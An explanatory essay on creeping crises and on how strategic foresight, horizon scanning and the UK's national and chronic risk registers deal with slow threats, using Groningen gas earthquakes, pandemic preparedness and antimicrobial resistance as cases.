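# Strategic foresight and horizon scanning as remedies for creeping crises

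## What creeping crises are and why governments are urged to look ahead

A creeping crisis is a threat that builds over years, causing smaller incidents along the way, without an adequate response from the authorities. Common examples are antibiotic resistance, climate change and the long-expected pandemic that arrived as Covid-19. Governments use two related methods to look for such threats early. Strategic foresight examines several possible futures in a structured way to inform present decisions. Horizon scanning, usually the first step of foresight, is the systematic search for early signs of change. Some governments also publish registers of national risks, and some parliaments have committees for the future. It is still unclear how much any of this helps against slow threats. A newer question is whether similar bodies could notice a gradual loss of oversight over AI, meaning a decline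 in people's ability to understand, check, correct or stop what AI systems do.

Governments find slow threats awkward partly because they divide the work between risk managers, who monitor and regulate dangers that everyone already agrees on, and crisis managers, who take over when something has gone wrong. *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management* (Boin and Lodge, 2019) describes how thoroughly European bureaucracies have adopted both practices over two decades, including crisis rooms and trained communications teams. A creeping crisis is neither an agreed risk nor an emergency, so it tends to be no one's responsibility.

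International bodies have urged governments to look further ahead for some time. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, first issued a recommendation on "critical risks" in 2014 and consulted the public on a revised draft in January and February 2026. In that draft, it advises governments to build preparedness through foresight analysis. According to the OECD's *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations*, few governments use foresight methods systematically, and those that do connect them too loosely to policymaking.

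### Four elements of the definition

The working definition of a creeping crisis comes from *Hiding in Plain Sight*, an article by the political scientists Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) that appeared as Covid-19 was spreading. It describes a threat that develops over time and across places, and that endangers either the systems people need to survive or values that most of a society holds. Precursor events foreshadow the threat, political and public attention to it varies, and authorities address it "impartially or insufficiently". Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard evidently meant "partially", since their book of case studies, *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), restates the last element as a "partial or insufficient response".

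Creeping crises differ from those that most crisis research has studied because they develop slowly. An older typology, which sorts crises by how quickly they begin and end, classes them as slow in both respects, unlike a hijacking, which begins and ends fast. The threat can stay unchanged for years, accelerate briefly, and even recede. It can also begin far away, as when drought and war in Syria contributed to a border crisis in Europe. To explain the long build-up, Boin and colleagues draw on two theorists of disaster. Barry Turner wrote of an incubation period in which small faults accumulate unseen. Charles Perrow added that where systems depend closely on each other, a fault in one can spread to another before anyone understands it.

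A precursor event is a smaller incident that arises from the same underlying process as the larger crisis. Forest fires are precursor events for climate change, and leaks of personal data are precursor events for the mass accumulation of such data by companies and states. People can see a forest fire and still treat it as an isolated incident, to be put out and forgotten. A competent response can even make matters worse, because people worry less while the underlying process continues.

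The 2021 book distinguishes between expert, media and political attention, which need not rise and fall together. Political agendas have room for only so many problems at once, and the public tires of most of them quickly. A problem's size has little effect on whether it gets onto the agenda. Usually an event has to focus everyone's attention on it, and even then the effect may be brief.

This only partly explains the insufficient response. A politician who acknowledges a slow threat also becomes responsible for it and will be asked why nobody acted sooner. Acting can also require sacrifices, since people often value what produces the threat, such as cheap antibiotics, free movement or fossil fuels. A society may see the danger clearly and still choose to live with it, treating only the occasional outbreak.

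Because this last element makes a poor response part of the definition, a threat that officials spotted and dealt with in time does not count as a creeping crisis. A collection of creeping crises therefore contains only failures and cannot show how often early detection works. Boin and colleagues do list successful cases among the things researchers still need to find. The 2020 article is also careful to allow that many problems go away by themselves. The definition makes this easy to overlook, and Ekengren has since written that creeping crises will lead to "explosions" if nobody acts.

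### How a threat and the attention to it come apart

The growth of the threat and the attention people pay to it are the two variables behind the four elements. The first is, at least in principle, a matter of fact, such as whether there are more resistant bacteria this year than last. The second is a social process. Each can have its own tipping point, and the two need not come at the same time. A threat may suddenly escalate after growing gradually, and attention may reach the level at which politicians feel they have to act.

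Groningen, a province in the north of the Netherlands, lies on one of the world's largest gas fields and has no natural earthquakes. Extraction began in 1963, and in December 1986 a tremor of magnitude 2.8 struck near a smaller field at Assen, in the neighbouring province of Drenthe. A local geographer, Meent van der Sluis, blamed the gas industry. The operator NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, dismissed this as a fairy tale and accepted a connection only after an official study in 1993. From 2000 the company took more gas from the Groningen field, and the earthquakes there became more frequent and more severe.

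National attention lagged behind the earthquakes. *Groningers before Gas*, the report of the Dutch Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, found that a magnitude 3.5 earthquake in 2006 led to more than 400 damage claims but drew almost no notice outside the province. A magnitude 3.6 earthquake at Huizinge in August 2012 put the subject on the national agenda, and in January 2013 the mining regulator advised the minister to reduce extraction as soon as possible. The minister ordered 14 studies instead, and extraction reached a record level that year. Cuts began in 2014, but the cabinet decided to close the field altogether only after another earthquake, at Zeerijp in January 2018.

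The Zeerijp earthquake measured 3.4, weaker than Huizinge and exactly as strong as one that hit the Drenthe village of Roswinckel in 1997. After Roswinckel, the authorities commissioned more research and carried on, so the strength of the shock can hardly explain why they responded differently in 2018. By then residents had organised, courts had ruled against the extraction plans, and the bills for compensation and for strengthening houses had made the gas far less profitable. In the book by Boin and colleagues, Alexander Verdoes and Arjen Boin attribute the long delay to the country's dependence on the gas, which supplied about 18% of state revenue in the 1980s, and to active efforts by the company and the ministry to keep the problem out of view. Those efforts make Groningen a harsher case than most, since slow threats often get no attention even when nobody is suppressing them.

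### The vocabulary of looking ahead

In the Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021), Ekengren argues that studying the future can help even with a known threat, because people may struggle to imagine its consequences. The authorities had ranked pandemics among the greatest threats for years, but were still slow to act on Covid-19 until March 2020. They knew about the danger in general, but found it hard to picture when a pandemic might break out and what it would do to their own country and towns. Scenarios, which describe a possible future in some detail, can help them picture this.

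Scanning alone does not supply it. Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, complains that clients and even practitioners treat scanning and foresight as the same thing. Cuhls defines foresight as "the systematic debate of complex futures", and the word that matters is "debate": people with a stake in the outcome argue over alternatives. Horizon scanning is a search. It can be wide open or keep to one field, and software can do a good part of it. In the cycle that an expert group drew up for the European Commission, foresight has four phases:

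- gathering strategic intelligence, which is where most scanning belongs;
- sense-making, or working out what the findings mean for the people who will use them;
- selecting priorities;
- implementation, which means preparing the decision or designing the new strategy.

An organisation that stops after the first phase has interesting findings but nobody assigned to act on them. Cuhls bases this argument on a 2015 study of 27 scanning activities around the world, and reports that organisations often make too little use of the results. The study selected cases that were considered successful for their purpose, so it cannot show how common failure is. Cuhls also acknowledges that nobody has shown a direct link between following the four-phase cycle and getting good results.

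Official usage mostly agrees with this division of labour. The Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* describes horizon scanning as one of several techniques that British officials can use. In *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, a method for the OECD, Polchar also puts scanning before structured foresight. The term "strategic foresight" is less settled. Cuhls would keep it for work that starts from a goal a government has already fixed, while the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) uses it for exploring plausible futures and developing strategies to prepare for them. The wider sense is more common in government, and it is the one that matters for slow threats, where there is often no agreed goal to start from.

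Horizon scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that may or may not become important. The rattling of teacups in the village of Loppersum in 1976 was a weak signal. The earthquakes of 2006 and 2012, which caused visible damage, were precursor events. *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025), from the UK Government Office for Science, retains a definition from a 2013 review, under which scanning covers threats and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". Elected politicians have the least to gain from acting on issues that far ahead.

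Three further terms describe what a government can do with a threat once somebody has identified it. A national risk register is a government's published list of serious risks, usually ranked by likelihood and impact. An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly to see whether a threat is growing, such as the yearly number of earthquakes above a certain strength. A trigger is a value of that indicator, agreed in advance, at which a named body must decide or act.

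Groningen again shows why the words "in advance" matter. In 1990 experts believed that earthquakes from gas extraction could not exceed magnitude 3. They raised the limit to 3.3 in 1993, to 3.8 after Roswinckel, and later to 3.9. Without an agreed point at which somebody had to reconsider the extraction itself, each unwelcome measurement could lead to little more than a new estimate.

### From general advice to a chain of four links

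In their 2020 article, Boin and colleagues offered only the outline of a remedy, borrowed from immunology. Society should detect anomalies, assess whether they are dangerous, and neutralise the dangerous ones without causing new harm. Their 2021 book advised practitioners directly, telling them first to "organize the radar", that is, to set up detection deliberately instead of trusting that somebody will notice. This is harder than ordinary early warning because the signs of a slow threat are scattered across ministries, professions and countries.

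Boin and colleagues also want governments to build attention to a threat, because if officials wait for it to rise unaided, they will have a full crisis to manage by the time it does. They advise building the capacity to intervene as well. Crisis managers can deal with a single incident, but the underlying process may call for scientists, companies, charities and diplomats, and for people with enough standing to ask the public for sacrifices. Finally, they warn against false closure, the belief that a threat is over because its latest outbreak has ended. They admit that all this advice is general. The hard questions are more specific, such as which office monitors threats and which findings oblige a minister to respond.

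Ekengren (2026), in *Creeping crises in the Baltic Sea Region*, offers eight strategies for people who want policymakers to act. One is to estimate what the eventual crisis would cost if governments did nothing, using damage that has already occurred at home or in neighbouring countries. Others are to give the work its own multi-year budget, bring researchers into the civil-service team as full partners, and settle new policies and institutions in the weeks after a warning incident, while people still care. In a comment on the piece, officials who coordinate security policy for the EU's Baltic Sea strategy suggest that governments also set shared indicators and thresholds for early action.

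Nearly all of the eight strategies are about getting people to care about known threats rather than discovering new ones, which makes sense if, as the 2021 case studies suggest, experts already knew about most creeping crises. But if officials impose drastic measures while the danger is still uncertain, they can lose the public's trust, which makes the next warning harder to act on. Garančovská and Brusenbauch Meislová (2025) raise a related worry about the European Union, where calling more and more issues crises may erode the legitimacy that crisis management relies on.

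Together, these accounts describe four successive steps. Someone notices a sign, someone correctly interprets it as part of a larger process, someone brings that interpretation to a person or body with the authority to respond, and that person or body acts. The immunological outline and the foresight cycle both cover the third step only briefly, although a scanning unit and a minister may have very little contact with each other.

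In Groningen, a geographer had noticed the sign and interpreted it correctly by the end of 1986, but official experts did not agree until 1993. The minister received the regulator's advice to cut extraction in January 2013, and the decision to close the field came five years later. Better detection might have shortened the first delay, but it would not have shortened the last one, because the minister already had the warning. Any remedy for creeping crises has to strengthen at least one of the four links, and it will do little good if the failure is in another link.

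## National risk registers and how they score slow threats

National risk registers help a government interpret dangers already noticed and assign each one to a department that can act. The UK has published a register since 2008. It is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document used by central departments and local emergency planners. The public version merges some of the most sensitive risks and omits others, and new risks can reach it late. A briefing on the UK Parliament website describes a cyber attack on the police as a new entry in the classified assessment, "not yet in the public version". That risk appeared in the public register in July 2026.

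### One risk from identification to lead department

Under the method in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), officials first ask experts in departments, the devolved governments, universities and industry which risks to include in the assessment. They want a set that represents the range of emergencies well enough for planners to prepare for common consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, rather than a list of every possible danger. Each risk then goes to a department, which owns and scores it. The Department of Health and Social Care does this for pandemics.

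The department next writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after highly unlikely variants are excluded. In the pandemic scenario in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), an unknown pathogen, "disease X", makes up to half the population ill.

The department estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism, the window is two years because these threats change faster. For these risks, officials also weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets. The department converts the percentage to a score from 1 to 5. The impact score combines marks of 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The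 likelihood bands are the same in 2025 and 2026. The impact examples below come from the 2025 edition.

| Score | Likelihood: chance of the scenario within the window | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

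A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the level the government calls catastrophic. The impact scale does not distinguish between disasters above a fairly low threshold. On the scale for deaths, an accident that killed 1,100 people would score 5, the same as the 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, which allowed for up to 840,000 deaths.

Outside experts then challenge the draft. They look for gaps and inconsistent scores. They may also point out long-term trends, but only as context for the risk the department has submitted. In its update on the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations, the UK government (2025) reported that it had set up five standing advisory groups for this work and was recruiting three more.

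The result is a dot on a matrix with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Both scales are logarithmic, and each likelihood band is about five times as likely as the one before. In the detailed entries, lines extending from the dot show how unsure the assessors are, and they can be long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that the likelihood of a large digital outage ranges from 1% to over 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic.

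The verbal labels also cause some confusion. The 2026 guide calls a 5–25% chance "high", but it is "highly unlikely" on the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), published by the BCI, a professional body for business-continuity managers, accordingly says that a pandemic has "a high likelihood of occurring", while Infosecurity Magazine described cyber attacks with the same likelihood score as highly unlikely.

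The department that owns a risk leads planning, response and recovery. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates departments, shares the lead on pandemics because a pandemic would affect every part of government. It has written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when it should take charge. Those thresholds are for managing an emergency and do not oblige anyone to reduce a danger that is still growing.

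### The additions of July 2026

The latest edition has 95 risks, up from 89. In *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the Cabinet Office counts seven new ones, but that announcement and the guide between them name eight:

- interference in the democratic process;
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure;
- other national disruption to data infrastructure;
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure;
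- a cyber attack on police systems;
- digital resilience failure, an entry that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024;
- disruption to the criminal justice system;
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network.

Seven fits the totals better, since the government also removed one risk, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. The guide does not mention the police entry, so that may be the one counted differently in the official figure.

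Most of these are sudden failures or attacks. Democratic interference is the exception. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its entry includes "deterioration of the online information space", which happens gradually and has no obvious date. To score its likelihood, officials have to tie it to a particular event, such as interference in one election.

The same edition raised the impact score for failure of water infrastructure from 1, the lowest score, in the 2025 matrix to 5 in 2026. The UK government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much larger effects on essential services than it had expected. The water network can hardly have changed that much in eighteen months, so a low score may mean only that nobody has yet looked closely, which is common for slow threats.

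### What a five-year window does to a slow threat

Suppose that a disaster has a constant 0.2% chance of happening in any one year. The chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^n$$

Over five years this gives 0.996%, just inside the second-lowest likelihood band. Over thirty years the same hazard gives 5.8%, which would score a 4 if the register used a window that long. A government deciding how many vaccines to stockpile may well prefer the five-year figure, but it is the wrong one for a government building a reservoir or training doctors.

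Slow threats also usually grow, so a five-year window understates their long-term risk even more. If one hazard has a constant 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and another starts at 0.1% but doubles every five years, each has a 0.5% chance over the next five years and gets the same score of 2. Over thirty years, the steady hazard has a 3% chance of causing the disaster and the growing one about 27%.

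Regular rescoring may not solve this. If officials rescored the growing hazard every five years, its chance per window would run 0.5%, 1.0%, 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.7% and 15%. It would keep its score of 2 at the first review, because the second figure is 0.996% before rounding, and move to 3 only after ten years, when the annual danger had quadrupled. Since January 2025 the government has updated its assessments on a rolling basis, which lets it react sooner to new evidence, but scores this coarse can still hide a steady rise from anyone who sees only the public matrix. Officials who see the underlying percentages may notice it.

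Some slow threats do not fit the format at all. The likelihood score is the chance that a discrete event will happen at least once, but antibiotic resistance is already happening. Scoring it at 100% would put it in the top band with everything above 25%, which would not help anyone plan. Impact is also hard to score, because it depends on how widely, how severely and for how long a particular scenario does harm, and resistance does its damage gradually, starting before the five-year period and continuing after it.

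The UK government last included chronic risks in its national risk register in 2020. It explains that their "systemic and enduring nature" makes the usual scoring less effective. The register now covers only acute risks, those that might require an emergency response, and the government assesses 26 chronic risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025).

A slow threat often remains in the register only as its precursor events. Climate change makes heatwaves, wildfires and several kinds of flood more likely, and each has its own entry and its own dot on the matrix, but the matrix has nowhere to show their combined risk. However, the 2026 guide requires the departments that own risks to show, at every update, how chronic risks appear in and worsen the acute ones, which should at least make the connection visible in individual entries.

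### How Switzerland and the Netherlands do it

Switzerland avoids the window problem for most hazards by expressing likelihood as a frequency. In *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2020*, the Federal Office for Civil Protection gives a 0.2% annual chance as once in 500 years, a figure that stays the same however far ahead the reader is looking. The office estimates damage on twelve indicators, converts them into Swiss francs and adds them up, so a pandemic does not score the same as a much smaller disaster. For deliberate attacks, where frequencies mean little, it judges plausibility instead. But the Swiss method still starts from events, 44 types in that edition, so a gradual loss is as hard to place there as in Britain.

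The Dutch method differs most in who does the scoring. A network of research institutes and government agencies, including the national public health institute, prepares the national risk analysis, so the assessment does not depend on each ministry scoring its own risks. In the UK, the department that scores a risk may also have to pay for reducing it. The Dutch analysts consider damage to six national interests, including ecological security and social and political stability, which slow threats often harm. They too estimate likelihood over five years, so the arithmetic above also applies to their work.

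### Pandemic influenza as a test of influence

The British register had its most important test in 2020, with the COVID-19 pandemic. It had listed pandemic influenza among the gravest risks since its first edition in 2008. The 2017 edition's scenario was that up to half the population could fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people could die. If a high ranking leads to thorough preparation, the UK should have been ready for an influenza pandemic.

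The 2017 register listed emerging infectious diseases separately from influenza, with a scenario of several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was the kind of disease that entry described, but it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, which was harm on the scale of the influenza entry.

The UK government has since explained that it expected any new respiratory pathogen to spread quickly through close contact and leave few easy countermeasures, so it assumed that a plan for influenza would largely serve for other such diseases. This had some basis, since both influenza and another respiratory disease would require plans for mass vaccination and many deaths. But the influenza plans were based on the assumption that the virus would spread whatever anyone did, and they offered little help with large-scale testing and tracing or with deciding whether to order a lockdown.

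The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a statutory public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett, published its Module 1 report on resilience and preparedness in July 2024. It concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and it found five major flaws in how the government had assessed risk:

- It relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza.
- It planned for coping with the effects of a disease and neglected how to stop it spreading.
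- It gave too little thought to how one risk can set off or worsen others.
- It failed to appreciate long-term risks and their effect on vulnerable people.
- It did not connect the assessment of a risk closely enough to a strategy for dealing with it.

A high ranking on a risk register does not guarantee that the government will keep its plans current. Pandemic influenza was at or near the top of the UK's register for nearly a decade, yet the government had not properly updated its 2011 influenza strategy by the time Covid-19 arrived.

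This is a single case, and although the register did not lead to enough preparation, the country did have stockpiles and plans. The result is still discouraging for slow threats, because pandemics suit the register format unusually well. A pandemic has a recognisable beginning, obvious victims and a department in charge.

### What became of Exercise Cygnus

The government also had a direct warning about its influenza plans. In October 2016, more than 950 people from central and local government, the health service and other bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient to handle such a pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. Social care was a particular worry, because hospitals under pressure would want to discharge patients into a system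 that might have no room for them.

Ministers at first responded by setting up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in 2017 to carry out the improvements. From late 2018, preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took priority, and the board did not meet for about a year. In *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, found that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time staff to preparing for a no-deal exit. By June 2020 the government had completed eight of the 22 lessons. It did not publish the report on the exercise until October 2020, four years after the exercise.

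Some of the work was useful. Emergency legislation that officials had drafted for an influenza pandemic became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. Some witnesses told the Inquiry that planning for a no-deal exit had improved the country's readiness, for example by teaching officials about the supply chains for medicines. Even so, officials gave the remaining lessons lower priority than preparing for a no-deal exit, which was more urgent and, unlike a pandemic, had a fixed date.

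Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held before Cygnus in February 2016, came closer to the Covid-19 pandemic because it simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. The participants wanted more work on quarantine and on what South Korea had learned from its outbreak the year before. Cygnus was far bigger because influenza was the larger risk on the register. The government's choice of scenario therefore affected its rehearsals as well as its plans.

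### What the reviewers asked for and what has changed

The National Audit Office found problems that better scoring would not have solved. The government had not explicitly agreed how much risk it was willing to accept for an event like Covid-19. Without that agreement, a minister cannot tell from a catastrophic score whether current preparations are enough. The auditors also found no detailed plans for shielding the most vulnerable people, supporting jobs or coping with disrupted schooling.

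A House of Lords committee on risk assessment and planning reached similar conclusions in December 2021. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, cast doubt on the UK's long-term planning and found the country insufficiently prepared for a major threat, according to Behr in *Is the UK Prepared for a Major Threat?* The committee wanted more openness about risks and a general capacity to cope with surprises, rather than separate plans for each predicted emergency. It also asked for a government chief risk officer to lead a new office for preparedness. The government did not create that office, but it later appointed a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement on risk.

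The Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the method behind the classified assessment. The Academy's *Building resilience* sets out seven principles, which emphasise exploring uncertainty, stating assumptions openly and accepting challenge from different perspectives. The Academy also questioned how much weight likelihood should carry, because estimates for rare disasters are poor, and wanted planners to pay more attention to impact and to how well prepared the country is.

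The Cabinet Office (2023) announced the 2023 register as the product of the most substantial review of the classified assessment since it began, and credited both the Academy and the Lords inquiry. The review kept the fundamentals of the method, but it affected slow threats by extending the window for non-malicious risks from two years to five. For the hazard with a 0.2% annual chance, this raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1.0%, but the score remains 2. The 2023 edition also replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario.

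The Covid-19 Inquiry asked for bigger changes in its third recommendation, which was to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and to assess a wider range, including how long-term and short-term risks interact. The UK government promised to begin reviewing the method in late 2025. It has also started a pilot with the Academy of an assessment that would compare the impact of a broad range of scenarios with the country's capability to respond to them. Planners could then give attention to a dangerous gap in capability even when the likelihood score was low. This would help with slow threats if somebody could describe their eventual consequences well enough to test capabilities against them, but it is still an approach for responding to emergencies.

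Progress since then is clearest on pandemics. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise PEGASUS, the country's largest ever pandemic exercise, and its early findings went into a new preparedness strategy in March 2026. The full report is due in winter 2026. If it appears on time, the public will have waited about a year for it, compared with four years for the Cygnus report. The government also, for the first time, had a dedicated team play devil's advocate in its 2026 review of 23 response capabilities.

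The change to the scoring is taking longer. The Cabinet Office is still reviewing how to include multiple scenarios for each risk, and will begin applying the findings in 2027, more than two years after the Inquiry's report. Most of the evidence for these improvements comes from the government's own progress reports, which list the groups, plans and reviews that officials have created. It is much harder to establish whether ministers would now act on a warning like the one from Cygnus.

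The register has limited reach outside government, even where its warnings are clear. The BCI found that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry risk registers when they scan for threats. Only 3.4% of the practitioners it surveyed named a pandemic or other non-occupational disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years, although the register ranks a pandemic among the most severe risks to the country.

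In *Are we ready?* (2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded in November that most resilience plans were out of date because they cover one emergency at a time rather than several that happen together or trigger each other. The Inquiry had criticised the same weakness two years earlier. In the UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the committee first proposes a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience.

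## The UK's separate assessment of chronic risks

In July 2025 the UK government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, its first separate assessment of threats that cause damage over years. It came out alongside the Resilience Action Plan, a strategy for assessing the country's resilience, helping the public and businesses prepare, and strengthening the public bodies that handle emergencies. Officials had finished a classified version in September 2024. The public version lists 26 risks under seven themes.

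| Theme | Chronic risks |
|---|---|
| Security | terrorism; serious and organised crime; fraud and illicit finance |
| Technology and cyber security | cyber threats; end-to-end encryption; reliance on digital platforms; dominance of global technology companies; AI |
| Geopolitical | challenges to international institutions; state threats |
| Environmental | climate change; biodiversity loss; competition for critical minerals; pollution |
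| Societal | demographic change; disproportionate impact on vulnerable people; disinformation and misinformation |
| Biosecurity | antimicrobial resistance; animal diseases; foodborne diseases; plant pests; engineering biology; use of human biological data |
| Economic | reliance on global supply chains; emerging financial systems; skills shortages |

### Why slow threats left the matrix

Slow threats fit the register's matrix poorly, and they also need a different kind of response. The Cabinet Office's Resilience Action Plan argues that they call for changes in strategy, operations or policy rather than emergency action, so that the government can intervene before the harm occurs. Its example is flood defences, to which the government has committed £4.2 billion over three years. About 6.3 million properties in England are in areas at risk of flooding, and climate change could raise that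 to 8 million by mid-century.

According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government is addressing antimicrobial resistance* (2025), the health and environment departments at first feared that calling antimicrobial resistance a chronic risk would make it less visible within government and weaken its claim on funding. Officials later told the auditors that they thought this unlikely.

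They had some reason to worry, because much of Britain's emergency planning starts from acute scenarios. In a 2026 review, officials measured the country's response capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios. Chronic risks have no such scenarios, so officials could test them only through the emergencies they contribute to.

### How officials built the analysis

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science chose the risks by consulting experts inside and outside government, so the list consists of threats that specialists already recognised. This makes the analysis better suited to interpreting known threats than to discovering new ones.

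For each risk, officials first reviewed the published evidence and had other departments and academics challenge their draft. To look ahead, they used existing government scenarios and ran workshops where there were none. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

Each entry defines the risk, summarises current evidence, and gives examples of vulnerabilities, measures against the risk and the side benefits of acting. Each also has a section on the future, which separates short-term trajectories from longer-term uncertainties, and a diagram of connections with other risks.

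The diagrams are probably the most useful part for an emergency planner. The one for antimicrobial resistance links it to outbreaks of infectious disease, because patients may catch secondary infections that doctors can no longer treat, and to organised crime, because restrictions on antibiotics could create a black market. But the diagrams don't estimate how strong each link is, so a planner can't tell from them which one deserves more attention.

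The sections on the future have a similar limitation. The entry on antimicrobial resistance describes one future in which the world curbs its use of antimicrobials, as Britain has begun to do, and another in which hip replacements and caesarean sections become more dangerous. Both are reasonable, but the entry lists no observations that would show which was coming true.

### A five-step exercise for users

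The UK government also provides an exercise that organisations can run with a mixed group of their own experts, ideally over several sessions:

1. Choose several chronic risks, either at random, which may reveal unexpected connections, or because they matter most to the organisation.
2. Write short scenarios in which those risks combine, and keep the most challenging one.
3. Work out how the scenario might develop, from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. A diagram called a futures wheel helps with this, placing the first consequences in an inner ring and later ones further out.
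4. Devise responses under five headings: what to change now to reduce the impact, what to change to cope with it, what to take advantage of, what to continue regardless and what to begin closing down.
5. Pick the three most important responses, consider their cost and how to measure success, and test them with the people they would affect.

In the government's example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Firms try to hire more security staff, but many cannot because of a skills shortage. A firm that considered only one of these risks would not see that its hiring plan might fail.

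This exercise is a sensible way to test a plan, and it addresses Ekengren's point that people may know about a danger without being able to imagine its consequences. However, it is voluntary and does not ask participants to report their findings to anyone, so many organisations could find the same weakness without the government learning of it.

### What the entries leave out

To detect a creeping crisis, someone has to keep monitoring the threat and know when to warn others. The chronic-risk entries usually do not specify a responsible department, an indicator to follow, a threshold for action or a date for reviewing the risk. The acute register, by contrast, assigns each risk to a department. The classified version may contain more, but businesses and local planners cannot use it.

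Some of the statistics in the entries could become indicators. The disinformation entry reports that trust in news fell from 51% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, and researchers could keep measuring this. Others would be less useful, such as the headline figure for animal diseases. It is the number of diseases on an international list, 116, and would not show whether outbreaks in Britain were becoming more common.

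Without scores, the analysis also cannot rank the risks. Leaving out scores avoids the false precision of assigning a probability to something like demographic change, but it would give little help to a minister who had to choose which three of the 26 risks to fund work on.

The government acknowledges several other limits. It describes the analysis as "a snapshot in time" and warns that the measures listed against each risk may not be current policy. It also assesses only 25 of the 26 risks it lists. End-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message, has no entry because its effects are under review, according to a footnote.

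The government has promised a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until July 2029. According to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the purpose is to give the next government a clear picture of how the risks are developing. Officials update the classified assessment of acute risks several times a year, but four years could pass between editions of the chronic risks assessment. Although slow threats do not need weekly attention, a bad trend can become well established in that time.

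### Antimicrobial resistance as a test of listing

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria, fungi, viruses or parasites evolve to survive the drugs used against them. It is a good test because the threat is plainly slow and the data are unusually good. According to its entry, resistance caused about 1.3 million deaths worldwide in 2019, and severe antibiotic-resistant infections in England rose by 6.6% between 2020 and 2022 to nearly 58,000, "approaching pre-pandemic levels".

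That was already out of date, and a reader of the entry would conclude that infections were returning to normal when they had already reached a new high. Five months earlier, the National Audit Office had published a 2023 estimate of 66,824 infections, apparently on the same measure. This was 15.5% more than the year before, the largest annual rise in a decade, and above the pre-pandemic peak of 62,446 in 2019.

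The entry also cites the government's plans to tackle resistance but doesn't mention the results of the previous plan. That plan, which ran from 2019 to 2024, had five numerical targets, and the auditors found that the government had met only one, a year late.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Halve Gram-negative bloodstream infections linked to healthcare by 2023–24 | 1.5% below the 2016–17 level |
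| Cut certain drug-resistant infections in people by 10% by 2025 | 13% above the 2018 level in 2023 |
| Cut antimicrobial use in people by 15% by 2024 | 6% below the 2014 level in 2023 |
| Cut antibiotic use in food-producing animals by 25% by 2020 | 22.6% below the 2016 level in 2020; target met in 2021 |
| Be able to report how many prescriptions a diagnostic test or decision tool supports by 2024 | Not achieved |

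Gram-negative bacteria, which include *E. coli*, cause most bloodstream infections that patients acquire through healthcare. Officials had based the target for them on hospitals' earlier success in controlling MRSA, a resistant bacterium. MRSA proved a poor comparison, partly because Gram-negative bacteria live mainly in the gut, where ordinary hygiene measures have less effect. Covid-19 also disrupted the plan and made the figures hard to interpret, because infections and prescriptions fell in 2020 and then rose again.

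The plan contained 128 other commitments for the two departments, none with a deadline. By January 2024 the departments had completed seven and considered another 46 highly likely to succeed.

Antimicrobial resistance already had the departments, indicators and targets that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* leaves out, yet most of the targets were missed. The plan didn't require anyone to do more when the figures worsened. In 2022 the government dropped the Gram-negative target, and in the 2024–2029 plan it replaced both infection targets with a promise to prevent any increase from 2019–20. That promise allows about 62,000 drug-resistant infections a year, compared with the earlier target of about 53,000. Officials in Groningen had similarly adjusted the estimate of the largest possible earthquake when the measurements became uncomfortable.

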